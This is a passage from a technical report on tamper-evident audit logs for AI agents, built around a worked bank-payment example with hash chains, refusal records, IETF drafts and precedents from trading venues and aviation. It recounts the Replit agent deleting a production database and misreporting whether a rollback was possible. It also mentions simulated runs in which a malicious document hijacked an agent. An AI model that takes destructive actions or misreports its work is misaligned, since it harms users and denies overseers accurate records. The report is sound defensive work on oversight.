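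The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's posts about the rollback. He could have lost the data if he had believed the agent's false statement about the rollback. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described rollback as covering database changes. The same passage said rollback affected the "development environment", so a user might still have wondered whether it covered a live database.

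Other details are unclear. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but according to an interview with Masad quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit recovered it. Lemkin also told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement that it had deleted the database, because he would have found it was wrong. That is hard to reconcile with Masad's confirmation of the deletion.

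Bindschaedler and colleagues use this incident as their first test scenario. They want an investigator to be able to tell which tool call ran, which safeguard checked it and whether a person approved it. In the press accounts, the answers come mostly from the agent's messages and its user's posts. A log written by a gate would have contained the command, the database it targeted and the decision on it. It might also have shown that nothing was enforcing the freeze, since Lemkin later complained that Replit offered no way to enforce one.

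The signing key should stay with the gate for the same reason. If the key is on the agent's machine, anyone who takes over the agent can sign false entries that pass every check. Kodathala's gateway keeps its rules, keys and log on a host that the agent has no credentials for. It also writes each decision to the log before returning an answer, so the entry exists before the action can happen.

This arrangement has limits. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes and found that when an agent kept its built-in tools for running commands, editing files and using the web, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. Kodathala works for the company that released the gateway, which makes this a candid result. A gate also cannot directly confirm what Keller approved or whether the money arrived, so the approval and payment systems should sign their own statements, which the gate then copies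 into the outcome entry.

### The order of writing

The order is attempt, check, action, outcome. The gate should start the check only after it receives confirmation from the log that the attempt entry is on disk.

Logging the attempt before making the payment matters most when something crashes. If the gate fails between the two steps, the log contains an attempt without an outcome, and no money has moved. If it fails just after the payment, the log looks the same but the money has gone. In both cases, staff know from the open attempt which payment to check. If the bank logged only completed payments, the second crash would leave a payment with no entry.

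After a restart, the gate should check the status of pay-0417 in the payment system before doing anything else. Retrying could pay the supplier twice, unless the payment system rejects a second payment with the same identifier. With the two-entry design, a crash before the gate writes the outcome entry also loses the gate's decision. A separate decision record, as in Metere's three-record scheme, avoids this but requires more entries.

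An attempt entry, written before the action, should have no outcome field, so that nobody can record an outcome early. Microsoft's *Audit*, the documentation for an agent's logging module, tells developers to log sensitive operations before carrying them out. But the module's logging function sets the outcome to "success" unless the developer specifies something else. A developer who calls it first and keeps that default would record a success before anything had happened.

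### When the log is unavailable

The log will eventually be down when the agent tries to make a payment. Microsoft's documentation requires an action to be blocked if the module can't record it, which engineers call failing closed. The module relies on each piece of code that calls it to enforce this rule, so one forgotten check lets an unlogged action through. A gate makes the rule easier to enforce because every payment has to pass the same point.

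Failing closed delays the agent's work whenever the log is down. If the bank's agent spreads its 1,000 proposals evenly over an eight-hour day, a one-hour outage holds up 125 of them. Failing closed also lets anyone who can overload the log stop the bank's payments.

If the bank fails open instead, the 125 proposals go ahead with no entries. This gives an intruder or a dishonest employee a reason to disable the log before making a payment they want to hide. Stopping is usually better for payments, since most suppliers can wait an hour and a wrong transfer may be impossible to recover. Failing open could be better for an agent that shuts off a leaking gas valve.

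As a compromise, the gate could store signed, numbered entries on its own disk during an outage and copy them to the log afterwards. The bank would have to cap the payments made this way, for example at 50 payments of under 500 euros each, because a disk failure would destroy the only copy of their entries. When the log returns, the gate should record when the outage began and ended. If the log fails after a payment but before the gate has logged the outcome, the gate can keep the outcome on its own disk and refuse new proposals until it has copied the outcome to the log.

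Losing contact with an outside party that holds a commitment to the log is less serious. Bindschaedler and colleagues let actions continue in that case, which is reasonable because the entries are still being written.

### One fixed form for every entry

A hash depends on the exact bytes of an entry, and software can write the same information in many ways. These two lines describe the same payment:

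```
{"amount":4800,"payee":"Müller"}
{"payee": "Müller", "amount": 4800.0}
```

Two copies of the same entry will have different hashes if their fields are in a different order or their numbers are formatted differently. Databases and programming libraries often make these changes when they save and reload data, so an entry that nobody has tampered with could fail its check. After a few hundred false alarms, staff will stop investigating them, and a firm that did alter an entry could blame the formatting. The approval check would also fail, because the connector would compute a different hash from the approval system and refuse a legitimate payment.

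The remedy is canonical serialisation, rules that give each entry exactly one form in bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues use deterministic CBOR, a compact binary format with a fixed order for field names and a fixed encoding for numbers. For example, CBOR can store 480,000 in five bytes (1a 00 07 53 00) or nine, but the deterministic rules allow only the shortest version. Kodathala uses the more familiar JSON, sorting the field names and removing the spaces. That seems adequate for the five simple fields that each user's message code covers, but full entries contain data that is harder to reduce to a single form.

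Even with deterministic CBOR, the bank must make some choices about how to write its data. Deterministic CBOR treats the whole number 4800 and the decimal 4800.0 as different values, which is why the sample entry gives the amount in whole cents. The "ü" in Müller can be a single character or a "u" followed by a separate mark for the dots. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this as a problem with JSON, but deterministic CBOR has it too, so the gate should convert names to one form before hashing.

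A simpler safeguard for checking old entries is to store the exact bytes that the gate hashed and never rebuild them. The approval system and the connector still need common rules, because each has to compute the hash itself.

### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

Suppose the agent read the correct invoice and then paid a different supplier called Müller. The intent and context fields would show the mismatch. The model's written reasoning might also show that the agent had confused two suppliers, and the bank would then know what to fix.

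Bindschaedler and colleagues raise privacy and contract problems with recording a model's reasoning, which is also weak evidence. The Replit agent said it had panicked when it was questioned after the event. This sounds like a confession, but nobody can check it. Reasoning that the model writes before acting is closer to the event but may still omit what led to the action.

The bank could keep the reasoning in a separate encrypted store, delete it sooner than the log, and put only its hash in the attempt entry. If the bank later produced the text in a dispute, the supervisor could check that nobody had rewritten it since. This doesn't help when the contract forbids storage or the vendor never supplies the text. In those cases, the bank should design its log so that no claim about a payment depends on the reasoning.

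### Whether structured fields help an investigator

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether their fields make a log easier to search. They planted failures in simulated agent runs and compared lookups in named fields with text searches of plain JSON logs. They measured precision, the share of results that are correct.

In a run where a malicious document had hijacked the agent, a text search for the safeguard's check of a destructive command returned 79 matches, of which one was correct (a precision of 0.013). A search for the delegation behind the destructive action returned 13 matches, again with one correct (0.077). Lookups in the named fields had a precision of 1.0 and missed nothing on all five questions about that run. For one of those questions, the lookups recovered the whole chain of events that led to the harm, which could not be reconstructed at all from the plain logs.

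These figures probably overstate the advantage. The researchers invented the scenarios and chose the questions, and they acknowledge that simulated drills differ from independent investigations of real incidents. They ran the test once, against plain logs instead of a mature audit system, and they note that part of the improvement may come from the search software. The comparison also looks unfair to the text search, which used broad terms such as "guardrail" while the field lookup named the exact rule. A text search for that rule's name might have done much better.

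Still, a result field plausibly makes refusals easier to find. A text search of the bank's log for "refused" could also match an invoice reference such as "replacement for refused delivery", while a lookup in the result field would not. An investigator can read 79 matches in an afternoon, but a year of the bank's entries would produce far more matches.

### Competing draft standards

No log format has become standard yet, though a firm might prefer adopting one to designing its own. Anyone can post a proposal at the IETF as an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its authors renew it. Until a working group adopts it, the proposal is an individual draft with no official standing.

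*AID-1* (Watts, 2026), an individual draft by an independent researcher, covers identity, delegation, authorisation, evidence of actions and more in one architecture. Another IETF draft concentrates on auditing and has the participants in a task generate their own records, so that an auditor can link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a third, which specifies JSON records in a hash chain with optional signatures. They criticise it for having no way to disclose single entries and no evaluation. The three drafts overlap considerably, and a firm that builds its log around one may have to rebuild it.

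AI-Auth has gone further. Its status page, IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, shows that a working group adopted it and that AIMS has replaced it. But AIMS is still a work in progress, and Zhao notes that a "must" in such a draft applies only to implementations of it and creates no legal duty.

Commercial interests may also have influenced these drafts. The July version, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), lists authors from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Several of these companies sell identity and access products, and the draft makes an authorisation server central to the design. Their experience is a good reason to take the draft seriously, but their business might help explain why it covers permissions in such detail and doesn't require the log to record payment amounts.

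For now, the bank can keep its own format, put a version number in every entry, and store the payee, amount, decision and approval in separate fields. It could then convert its old entries to whichever standard is widely adopted, provided they contain the required fields.

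## Recording refused actions

A log of only the bank's 960 executed payments looks the same whether the gate stopped 36 others or the agent never proposed any others. In the first case, the agent regularly proposes payments it shouldn't make, and the gate catches at least some of them. In the second, nobody has seen the gate stop a payment. A supervisor would want to respond differently to the two cases, but she can't tell which one she has unless the bank also records refusals.

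### Where each kind of refusal happens

A payment can stop in five places, and some of them are out of the gate's sight.

| What stops the payment | Example at the bank | What should record it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | The payee is not on the list | The gate, with the rule and its version |
| A person | Keller notices that the invoice is a duplicate | The approval system, whose signed refusal the gate copies into the outcome entry |
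| A timeout | Nobody answers before the deadline | A timer in the gate, which closes the attempt |
| The model | The agent suspects a forged invoice and proposes nothing | The system that hands out the invoices |
| The harness | The model writes the amount as "4.800,00" and the harness can't read the call | A recorder between the model and the harness |

A timeout can easily go unrecorded because nothing happens to prompt an entry. The log then contains an attempt without an outcome, which could equally mean that the gate crashed or that Keller is still deciding. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), an individual IETF draft, proposes that a system write a record whenever it enters a state that someone may later need to reason about, instead of waiting for the matter to end. At the bank, the approval system would record that pay-0417 had joined Keller's queue, and the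 gate would close the attempt as expired if the deadline passed. The bank's log would still have two entries for each payment.

"Expired" should be a separate result from "refused by a person". None of the six refusals by a person in the running example is a timeout. If two were, the usual label would wrongly attribute those two results to staff decisions.

B also calls for deadlines to follow a rule fixed in advance, such as three times the usual wait for an answer, because nobody can judge whether a clock time given without a rule was reasonable. The draft mentions a measurement, reported on a mailing list, in which too short a deadline cut off about three quarters of long-running work. Keller took a little over four minutes to approve the printer's invoice. With a five-minute deadline, payments would expire at the bank every lunchtime, more because of its staffing than because of anything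 the agent did.

When the model refuses, it answers with text instead of a tool call, so the refusal never reaches the gate. The day's 1,000 proposals therefore leave out every invoice the agent declined to pay. If the accounts system records that it gave the agent 1,012 invoices, each of which should produce one proposal, the bank can tell that 12 produced none, but not why. The agent may have recognised a forgery or skipped an invoice by mistake. The bank could give the agent a tool for declining an invoice, with a field for the reason, and log those calls separately from payments, though the reason would still be the agent's own account.

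Malformed calls also never reach the gate, and SWE-agent's unrecorded refusals are a good reason not to rely on the harness to report such calls. Nobody has judged the payment at that point, so the bank should keep these calls separate from refusals by rule. They are still worth recording because a burst of them may mean that an update broke something or that someone is looking for a format the checks don't cover.

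### What refusal records are good for

Recorded refusals, which are usually kept to show that the gate works, show only that it can refuse. A gate that stopped 30 bad payments and missed 50 would produce the same 30 entries as one that missed none, so the supervisor still has to check the executed payments against the rules.

A refusal entry also doesn't prove that the payment was stopped. The bank's connector won't pay without an allowance from the gate, so a refusal there normally means that no payment was made. In what B calls an advisory deployment, the system that pays can ignore the gate, so "refused" records only the gate's decision. B would require every record to state whether its producer can also enforce the decision, which seems a simple way to prevent a serious misreading.

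Recorded refusals show what the agent keeps trying to do. If 14 of a day's 30 rule-based refusals involve the same unlisted account, someone may be feeding the agent forged invoices, and the bank can look for them before one is paid. To notice this pattern, the bank needs a record of the payee and amount of each refused payment. It also needs to count the invoices involved, because an agent that retries after every refusal can turn one mistyped account number into 14 entries.

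Refusals also count toward the denominator of any rate. The bank's full log shows that the gate and the staff refused 36 of 1,000 proposals, or 3.6%. The bank couldn't work out how often its agent proposes a forbidden payment from only the 960 that went through. The 3.6% covers only proposals that reached the gate. Another bank with an identical agent would report a lower rate if its harness filtered out bad calls earlier, so comparing refusal rates between firms is risky.

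Finally, people can contest a wrong refusal only if there is a record of it. The gate that Nian and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls. At that rate the bank's gate would stop about 12 legitimate payments a day, a third of all its refusals, though this is only a rough guide because the bank's gate and calls are different. A supplier waiting for 4,800 euros needs the bank to find the refusal and explain it. The record doesn't help a supplier who never hears about the refusal, so the bank also has to tell someone. It may have to withhold part of the reason, since a fraudster could use the exact limit above which a person checks a payment.

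The 36 refusals take up only 72 of the 2,000 entries, so storing them adds little to the log at this scale. An agent stuck in a loop could add far more, because it could propose the same forbidden payment thousands of times an hour. Dropping entries above a rate limit would lose the record just when it matters. Instead, the gate can suspend the agent after, say, 20 identical refusals, which keeps the log short and complete.

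### One outcome for every attempt

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), an individual IETF draft whose latest version dates from October, gives a simple rule for keeping refusals in a log. SCITT is an IETF architecture in which a firm signs a statement and registers it with a transparency service. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt that proves it is there. The draft specifies what the statements should contain when an AI system declines to generate text or images.

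The motivating case is xAI's model, Grok. By Kamimura's account, it generated millions of harmful images in January 2026 while xAI claimed that its moderation was working. Outsiders could not check whether Grok had refused anything.

Under the draft, each request produces an attempt record before any safety check begins. Exactly one outcome record then refers back to it, and that outcome is a denial, a generation or an error:

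$$\text{attempts} = \text{denials} + \text{generations} + \text{errors}$$

At the bank, executed payments take the place of generations, and the denials divide into refusals by rule and refusals by a person:

$$1{,}000 = 960 + 30 + 6 + 4$$

The totals are a quick check but a weaker one than the rule itself. If pay-0417 had two outcomes, one refused and one executed, and pay-0418 had none, the totals would still agree. The supervisor's software therefore has to match every attempt to its outcome by identifier. Kamimura lists what each kind of mismatch suggests:

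- an attempt without an outcome: the logging is incomplete, or the request is still open;
- an outcome without an attempt: someone fabricated the outcome, or the logging failed;
- several outcomes for one attempt: the data are unreliable.

Some mismatches have innocent causes. If the agent proposes a payment at 23:58 and a member of staff approves it after midnight, the attempt is still open at the end of the day. The bank should state in advance how long an attempt may stay open, as Kamimura recommends for requests that wait on a person.

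Logging each attempt before its outcome also makes it harder to log only the requests that turn out well. The previous version of the draft claimed that this prevented selective logging. In October Kamimura narrowed the claim: if a firm logs an attempt and then drops the refusal, a verifier can see an attempt with no recorded outcome. The verifier still can't see requests that the firm never logged.

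There is also a way to remove refusals afterwards without breaking the rule. Suppose the bank wants its agent to look better, so it deletes ten of the 30 refusals by rule together with their attempt entries. What remains is

$$990 = 960 + 20 + 6 + 4.$$

Every remaining attempt still has exactly one outcome, but the log has shrunk from 2,000 entries to 1,980, and the refusal rate has dropped from 3.6% to 2.6%. The ledger doesn't reveal the deletion, because none of the ten payments reached it. Kamimura acknowledges this gap and notes that closing it requires a commitment to the whole set of records. An outsider who already held the count of 2,000 entries would see that 20 were missing.

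Even the count can miss mislabelled refusals. If the gate records ten refusals as errors, the day's totals become 960 + 20 + 6 + 14, which still add up to 1,000, and the log still has 2,000 entries. The supervisor's best clue is the jump in errors from 4 to 14. A payment can end in an error only after the gate allows it, so the connector should have a record of trying to send every payment logged as an error. It would have no such record for the ten mislabelled refusals.

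The draft requires a firm to store a hash of the prompt and never the prompt itself, and Kamimura advises against quoting the prompt in the reason for refusal. This makes sense for an image generator, since a user may upload illegal pictures that the firm should not keep. However, an auditor who sees only hashes can count the refusals but cannot judge whether any of them was right. Hashing may also fail to hide the prompt, because someone with a list of likely prompts can hash each one and look for a match. For payments, it is better to encrypt the payee and amount so that an authorised reader can still recover them.

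In the draft, the reason for a denial, the policy applied and any note that a person was involved are all optional. A firm could follow the draft and still leave a refused customer with no recorded reason or policy to contest, so the bank's entries need more than the draft requires. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation, and no regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted a package of these records as evidence.

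### Drafts that cover agents

Kamimura's *Refusal Transparency* leaves refused actions by agents to another individual draft, Sabey (2026). In Sabey's draft, the operator attacks its own system with a published set of tests and signs a report on the results, but doesn't log everyday refusals. At the bank, one test might try to pay an account that is not on the list. The report would contain the gate's exact refusal message and the complete log of that attempt, so a reader could confirm that the log shows no executed payment.

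A dishonest operator could record one good run and publish it again every week. To prevent this, each report includes a seed, a 32-byte value from which the tests derive their identifiers and the order of some steps. Anyone can repeat the derivation, and an old recording won't match a new seed. The operator can also derive each seed from the previous report, which links a series of runs.

Sabey distinguishes a valid report from a successful one. If an attack gets through, the report records an "unexpected pass" and its signature is still valid, so a reader has to check separately that the number of refusals equals the number of attacks. The format usefully lets an honest operator publish its failures.

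A dishonest operator can still cheat, because it runs the tests itself and the report doesn't prove which build of the system it attacked. Sabey acknowledges both limits. He also argues that an operator gains nothing by trying many seeds, since the seed changes neither the attacks nor what the system must refuse. This holds for a gate with fixed rules, but a gate that relies on a language model may respond differently to the same attack each time. Its operator could repeat the tests until every attack failed and publish only that run.

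B's draft is closer to the bank's ordinary log. Most audit systems write a record only when an action happens, so refused actions leave no record. B would have the gate sign a record of every decision, allow or deny, and protect both kinds equally well. B claims that very few systems keep records of refused actions and almost none sign them. The claim may be right, but it needs better evidence, because B gives no figures and writes from experience with a product that signs both kinds of record.

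If the bank signs its October entries only when a supervisor later asks for them, the signature shows what the database contained on the day of signing, not what the gate decided in October.

For allowed actions, B also distinguishes between records that agree and records that show which event came first. The approval and the ledger may both show 4,800 euros to Müller Druck, but they would also agree if someone had written the approval an hour after the payment. The bank's single-use number establishes the order, provided the payment record includes it, because the connector can't use a number before it exists. A refusal that holds doesn't have this problem, since no payment follows it.

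| Draft | What the firm records | What a supervisor can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamimura | Each request for content and its one outcome | Whether logged requests and outcomes match | Requests that nobody logged |
| Sabey | Planned attacks and the system's responses | Whether the system stopped those attacks in that run | Its conduct between runs |
| B | Every decision to allow or deny | What the gate decided, and whether it could enforce the decision | Systems that never ask the gate |

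The bank's gate already signs every entry. The bank only needs to add a check that matches attempts to outcomes, and to test the gate regularly by attacking it.

### Rejected orders on trading venues

Financial regulation has required records of rejected requests for years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2016) lists the details that stock exchanges and other trading venues in the EU must keep about the orders they receive. One field identifies each event affecting an order, with codes that include REMO for an order the venue received but rejected, CAMO for one it cancelled, EXPI for one that expired and FILL for one that traded in full. Because the codes are separate, a venue can't record a rejection as an expiry without falsifying the record.

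The rules on identifiers are stricter than anything in the AI Act's logging articles. A venue must give every order an identification code, including rejected orders, whatever the reason for the rejection. It must also give every event a sequence number. The European Commission requires these numbers to ascend but not to be consecutive, so a gap doesn't prove that an entry was deleted. The bank would do better to number its entries consecutively.

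Venues must time every event by the clock of the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, except rejected orders, which they may time by another clock. The regulation doesn't give a reason, but it is probably that a venue can reject an order before it reaches the matching engine. The bank has the same problem with calls that stop in the harness, and can solve it the same way, by recording each refusal where it happens and noting which clock supplied the time.

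The European Commission wanted these records because an order's full history, including any rejection, can help authorities detect market manipulation and front running, which is trading ahead of a client's order. According to its memorandum on the regulation, investment firms report completed transactions by the end of the next working day, while firms and venues keep their order records for five years and produce them on request. The bank could manage the volume of its records in a similar way, by sending its supervisor daily totals and keeping the refusals available for inspection.

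ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, consulted on amending the rules but proposed no changes in its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025). It wanted to spare firms piecemeal reforms before a wider review, and the existing text continues to apply. A separate European Commission regulation (2025) requires crypto-asset platforms to keep data on all orders in a machine-readable format.

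The precedent supports recording refusals but doesn't show that firms will do so honestly. A trading venue has little reason to hide that it rejected a member's order, whereas the bank would be recording its own agent's mistakes. The gate's records would also miss any call that the harness drops before it reaches the gate, just as a venue's records miss orders that a broker's software blocks before sending.

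### Near misses in aviation

Aviation has long recorded incidents that could have become accidents. In October 1974 a United Airlines flight had an incident that the airline discussed only internally. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes it as foreshadowing the TWA flight 514 accident two months later. In 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) so that pilots, controllers and others could report such incidents in confidence. It had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023.

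A more recent case shows both the value of these records and how little they achieve unread. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. KBIA (2025), an American public radio station, reported what investigators then found in the data for October 2021 to December 2024:

| | Number | Share of commercial operations |
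|---|---|---|
| Commercial operations at the airport | 944,179 | |
| Close-proximity events between commercial aeroplanes and helicopters | 15,214 | about 1 in 62 |
| Events with less than 1,500 feet between them horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 | about 1 in 11,000 |

Counting only collisions over those 39 months would have turned up none, but the near misses included about two very close ones a month. The aviation news site FlightGlobal quotes Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, as saying the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the "FAA could have used any time". The NTSB's finding of probable cause includes the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and the available data. Homendy's testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), also lists a lack of proactive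 data sharing and analysis among the safety issues.

Someone at the bank has to read the refusals. At 36 a day, there will be about 9,000 in a working year, most of them dull. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. Two analysts screen each one within five working days and pick out those that deserve detailed study. The same routine would be reasonable for the bank.

The analogy is imperfect because in a near miss the safeguards almost failed, whereas a refusal by rule usually means that they worked. The closest equivalent at the bank is a bad payment that every rule allowed but a person stopped at the last moment. Some of the six refusals by a person may be of this kind, so staff should read those six first.

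Lawyers are likely to object that if the log shows the agent tried 14 times to pay a sanctioned company, an opponent in court can argue that the bank knew about the problem and carried on. Aviation also offers an answer to this objection, because pilots had a similar fear. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA launched its own reporting programme in 1975 and had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the information itself. NASA took over as custodian, and the FAA agreed to limit penalties.

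The FAA imposes no fine or suspension for a violation if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days, it was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the person had no other violation on record in the previous five years. US regulations also bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and criminal offences (quoted in NASA, 2016). NASA's reporting system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023.

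A financial supervisor could similarly agree not to penalise a bank for a payment that the gate refused, provided the bank logged it and investigated the cause. Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such provision. The agreement would also need different confidentiality rules from NASA's. NASA protects its reporters by removing their names and destroying the original reports, which works for learning lessons, but treating a decision log this way would make it useless as evidence. The bank could instead share anonymous summaries for learning and keep the log itself for disputes.

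### When refusals fall from 36 a day to 9

Suppose that a month later the gate and the staff refuse 9 payments in a day instead of 36. The agent may have improved, but the supervisor should check how many payments it proposed before the bank reports an improvement. If the agent proposed only 250, then 9 refusals are the same 3.6% as before.

If it still proposed 1,000, the rate has fallen to 0.9%. A fall that large would rarely happen by chance if refusals were independent, but retries make them cluster. A single bad invoice retried repeatedly on the first day could explain most of the difference, so she should also compare the number of distinct invoices.

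Next she should compare the versions of the rules. If version 13 replaced version 12 during the month, the bank can run the first day's 1,000 proposals through version 13. If version 13 still refuses 29 of the original 30, the rules didn't cause the fall. If it refuses only 7, they probably did. That isn't necessarily bad, since the bank may have added a dozen genuine suppliers to its list of payees. This test works only if the bank kept the details of the refused payments, and it can't reproduce the six decisions that people made.

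An unchanged version number isn't enough to rule out a looser gate. Someone may have edited the list of payees, or a fault may have switched off one of the checks. For this the bank needs seeded tests, payments that it submits on purpose knowing what the gate ought to do with them. Suppose it submits 20 forbidden payments on each of the two days and the gate refused all 20 on the first day:

| Rules | Second day's tests | Likely explanation of the fall |
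|---|---|---|
| Same version | The gate refuses all 20 | The agent has changed, or its invoices have |
| Same version | Some get through | A fault or an edited list has loosened the gate |
| New version | The gate refuses all 20 | Still unclear; replay the old proposals |
| New version | Some get through | The new rules are looser, by design or by mistake |

The bank can test whether the agent itself has improved by planting forged invoices among the real ones and counting how many the agent proposes to pay. A forged invoice reaches the agent first and the gate only if the agent proposes payment, so sending a test payment straight to the gate would not test the agent. If the agent used to propose paying 8 of 10 forgeries and now proposes paying 2, it has probably become better at spotting forgeries, or at least forgeries of that sort.

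Twenty tests aren't many. If the gate has begun to let through one forbidden payment in ten, 20 tests chosen at random will all end in refusal about 12% of the time, because

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

With 50 tests the chance drops to about 0.5%. The bank should also submit some harmless payments, since a gate that refuses everything would pass every test that uses a forbidden payment.

Someone outside the agent's team should choose the tests and give the auditors a list of their identifiers beforehand, so that the tests need no label that the agent or the gate could recognise. The payee accounts should belong to the bank, in case a payment goes through. The bank also has to count the tests separately from real traffic. Otherwise, twenty forbidden tests would raise the first day's attempts to 1,020 and its refusals to 56. Sabey avoids this problem by attacking a freshly built copy of the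 system, but the result then applies to the copy rather than the live system.

A supervisor who counts every refusal against the bank gives it a reason to reduce refusals. The bank could loosen the rules, which seeded tests would probably catch. Or it could add a filter in the harness that drops payments to unlisted accounts before they reach the gate. The gate's log would then contain 970 attempts, of which 960 ended in payment, 6 in a refusal by a person and 4 in an error. The bank's record would look better, although its agent would be proposing the same payments as before. Forbidden payments sent straight to the gate wouldn't reveal the filter, but a recorder between the model and the harness would, because it would show 1,000 calls and the bank would have to account for the 30 missing from the gate's log.

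## Storing entries so that changes show

After the gate writes an entry, the bank has to keep it unchanged for months or years on machines its own staff run. The bank can try to prevent changes or store the entries so that any change shows.

Access rights are the usual way to prevent tampering. The bank can let the gate's account add entries but not delete them, and give the agent's account no access at all. This works well against the agent and most employees, but does little against the administrator who assigns the rights, because she can give herself edit permission, change an entry, and then restore the old settings.

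Write-once storage accepts data once and never overwrites it. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, give recordable CDs, write-once disks and paper printouts as examples. They argue that only hardware of this kind can prevent deletion, since cryptography can only reveal it afterwards, and they mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. An administrator can't alter a printout, but she can shred it or print a different one with the same date. Crosby and Wallach, in the slides for *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), point out that commercial write-once devices are secure only if they work correctly, and they look for a way to make the log's keeper prove that it has behaved correctly.

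| Measure | Purpose | What an administrator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Prevention | Change the rights, edit the log, change them back |
| Write-once storage | Prevention | Destroy the medium, or fill a new one with different entries |
| Hashes that she can also edit | Detection | Edit an entry and recompute the hashes |
| Hashes that someone else holds | Detection | Destroy the log, but not replace it unnoticed |

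The bank should use both prevention and detection. Detection works only if someone runs the checks. Crosby and Wallach argue that if the keeper of a log knows nobody will examine part of it, the keeper can tamper with that part freely. Oversight staff at the bank could recompute the day's hashes every evening, which takes a computer very little time.

### A chain of four entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If $x_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $h_i$ is the entry's hash, then

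$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel x_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\parallel$ means joining two pieces of data. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value such as zero.

A real hash is too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy one that joins two numbers $a$ and $b$ by taking the remainder when $3a + 7b$ is divided by 97. It offers no security, because anyone can find two entries with the same hash. Suppose the log has four entries about two payments, and each entry is reduced to a two-digit code. The first digit is 1 for proposed, 2 for executed, 3 for refused and 4 for an error, and the second digit is the number of the payment.

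| Entry | What it records | Content | Previous hash, stored in the entry | The entry's own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment 1 proposed | 11 | 0 | 77 |
| 2 | Payment 1 refused | 31 | 77 | 60 |
| 3 | Payment 2 proposed | 12 | 60 | 70 |
| 4 | Payment 2 executed | 22 | 70 | 73 |

For entry 2, for example, $3 \times 77 + 7 \times 31 = 448$, which leaves a remainder of 60 on division by 97.

Suppose an employee wants the refusal to look like a technical error and changes entry 2 from 31 to 41. The hash of entry 2 is now 33, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 60, so the check between entries 2 and 3 fails. The other checks pass, so the bank knows where to look. If the employee also replaces the 60 in entry 3 with 33, the hash of entry 3 changes from 70 to 86. Entry 4 still contains 70, so the check between entries 3 and 4 now fails instead. Deleting entry 2 doesn't work either, because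 entry 3 contains 60 and would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 77.

### Where the chain fails

Entry 4 is the last entry, so no later entry contains its hash. If the employee changes it from 22 to 32 to make the executed payment look refused, its hash becomes 46 instead of 73 and every check still passes. She can also delete entry 4, or the last several entries, and the shorter chain will still pass. During an eight-hour day, a new entry reaches the bank's log about every 14 seconds, so a given entry isn't last for long. But the day's final entry stays last until the next morning.

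An employee who can edit the whole log can also finish the forgery she began at entry 2. She puts 33 in entry 3 and 86 in entry 4, which changes entry 4's hash from 73 to 24. All the links now match, so only someone who had already written down 73 can detect the change. Kodathala acknowledges the same limit for his gateway's log.

The gate's signatures make this harder because each one covers the stored previous hash as well as the content, so the employee would need the gate's key to re-sign entries 2, 3 and 4. She could still delete entries from the end without the key. An intruder who takes over the gate's machine may well find the key. If the gate uses a single permanent key, he could then re-sign every entry it ever wrote.

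### Keys that the gate destroys

Forward integrity means that an intruder who breaks into a machine can't undetectably change the entries it recorded before the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey's method, also published as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), achieves this by using message authentication codes and changing the key after every entry. These codes resemble signatures, except that the same secret key both makes and checks them.

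1. Before the first entry, the gate agrees on a secret key $A_1$ with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For entry $j$, the gate computes the chain's hash $h_j$ and a code $z_j = \text{MAC}_{A_j}(h_j)$, and stores both with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and permanently erases $A_j$.

If an intruder takes over after entry 1,200, he finds the key $A_{1201}$. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so he can't recover $A_{1200}$ or any earlier key. Without those keys he can't make a valid code for an altered version of the first 1,200 entries, though he can delete them. The trusted machine still has $A_1$, so it can compute all the later keys and check the whole log.

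In the original design, the encryption key for each entry also comes from that entry's $A_j$, so the intruder can't read the old entries either. This would matter to the bank, whose entries contain suppliers' account details. Schneier and Kelsey also have the logging machine write a closing entry and then destroy its last key, so an intruder can't cut off the final entries and close the log at an earlier point. The intruder also can't delete the whole log and claim that none existed, because the trusted machine took part in starting it.

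In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, Bellare and Yee (2001) formally define this kind of protection and prove that particular constructions achieve it. The constructions use a generator of random-looking keys. An attacker who steals the generator's current state learns nothing about the keys it produced earlier. One application is keeping access logs secure through a break-in.

Entries written after the break-in are unprotected, because the intruder has the current key. The entry in progress during the break-in may also be exposed, if he arrives before the gate has erased that entry's key. Investigators therefore can't use the log alone to establish when the break-in happened. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful intruder could leave his real break-in unlogged and stage a fake one hours later. An investigator who believed the staged time would trust hours of entries that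 the intruder had written.

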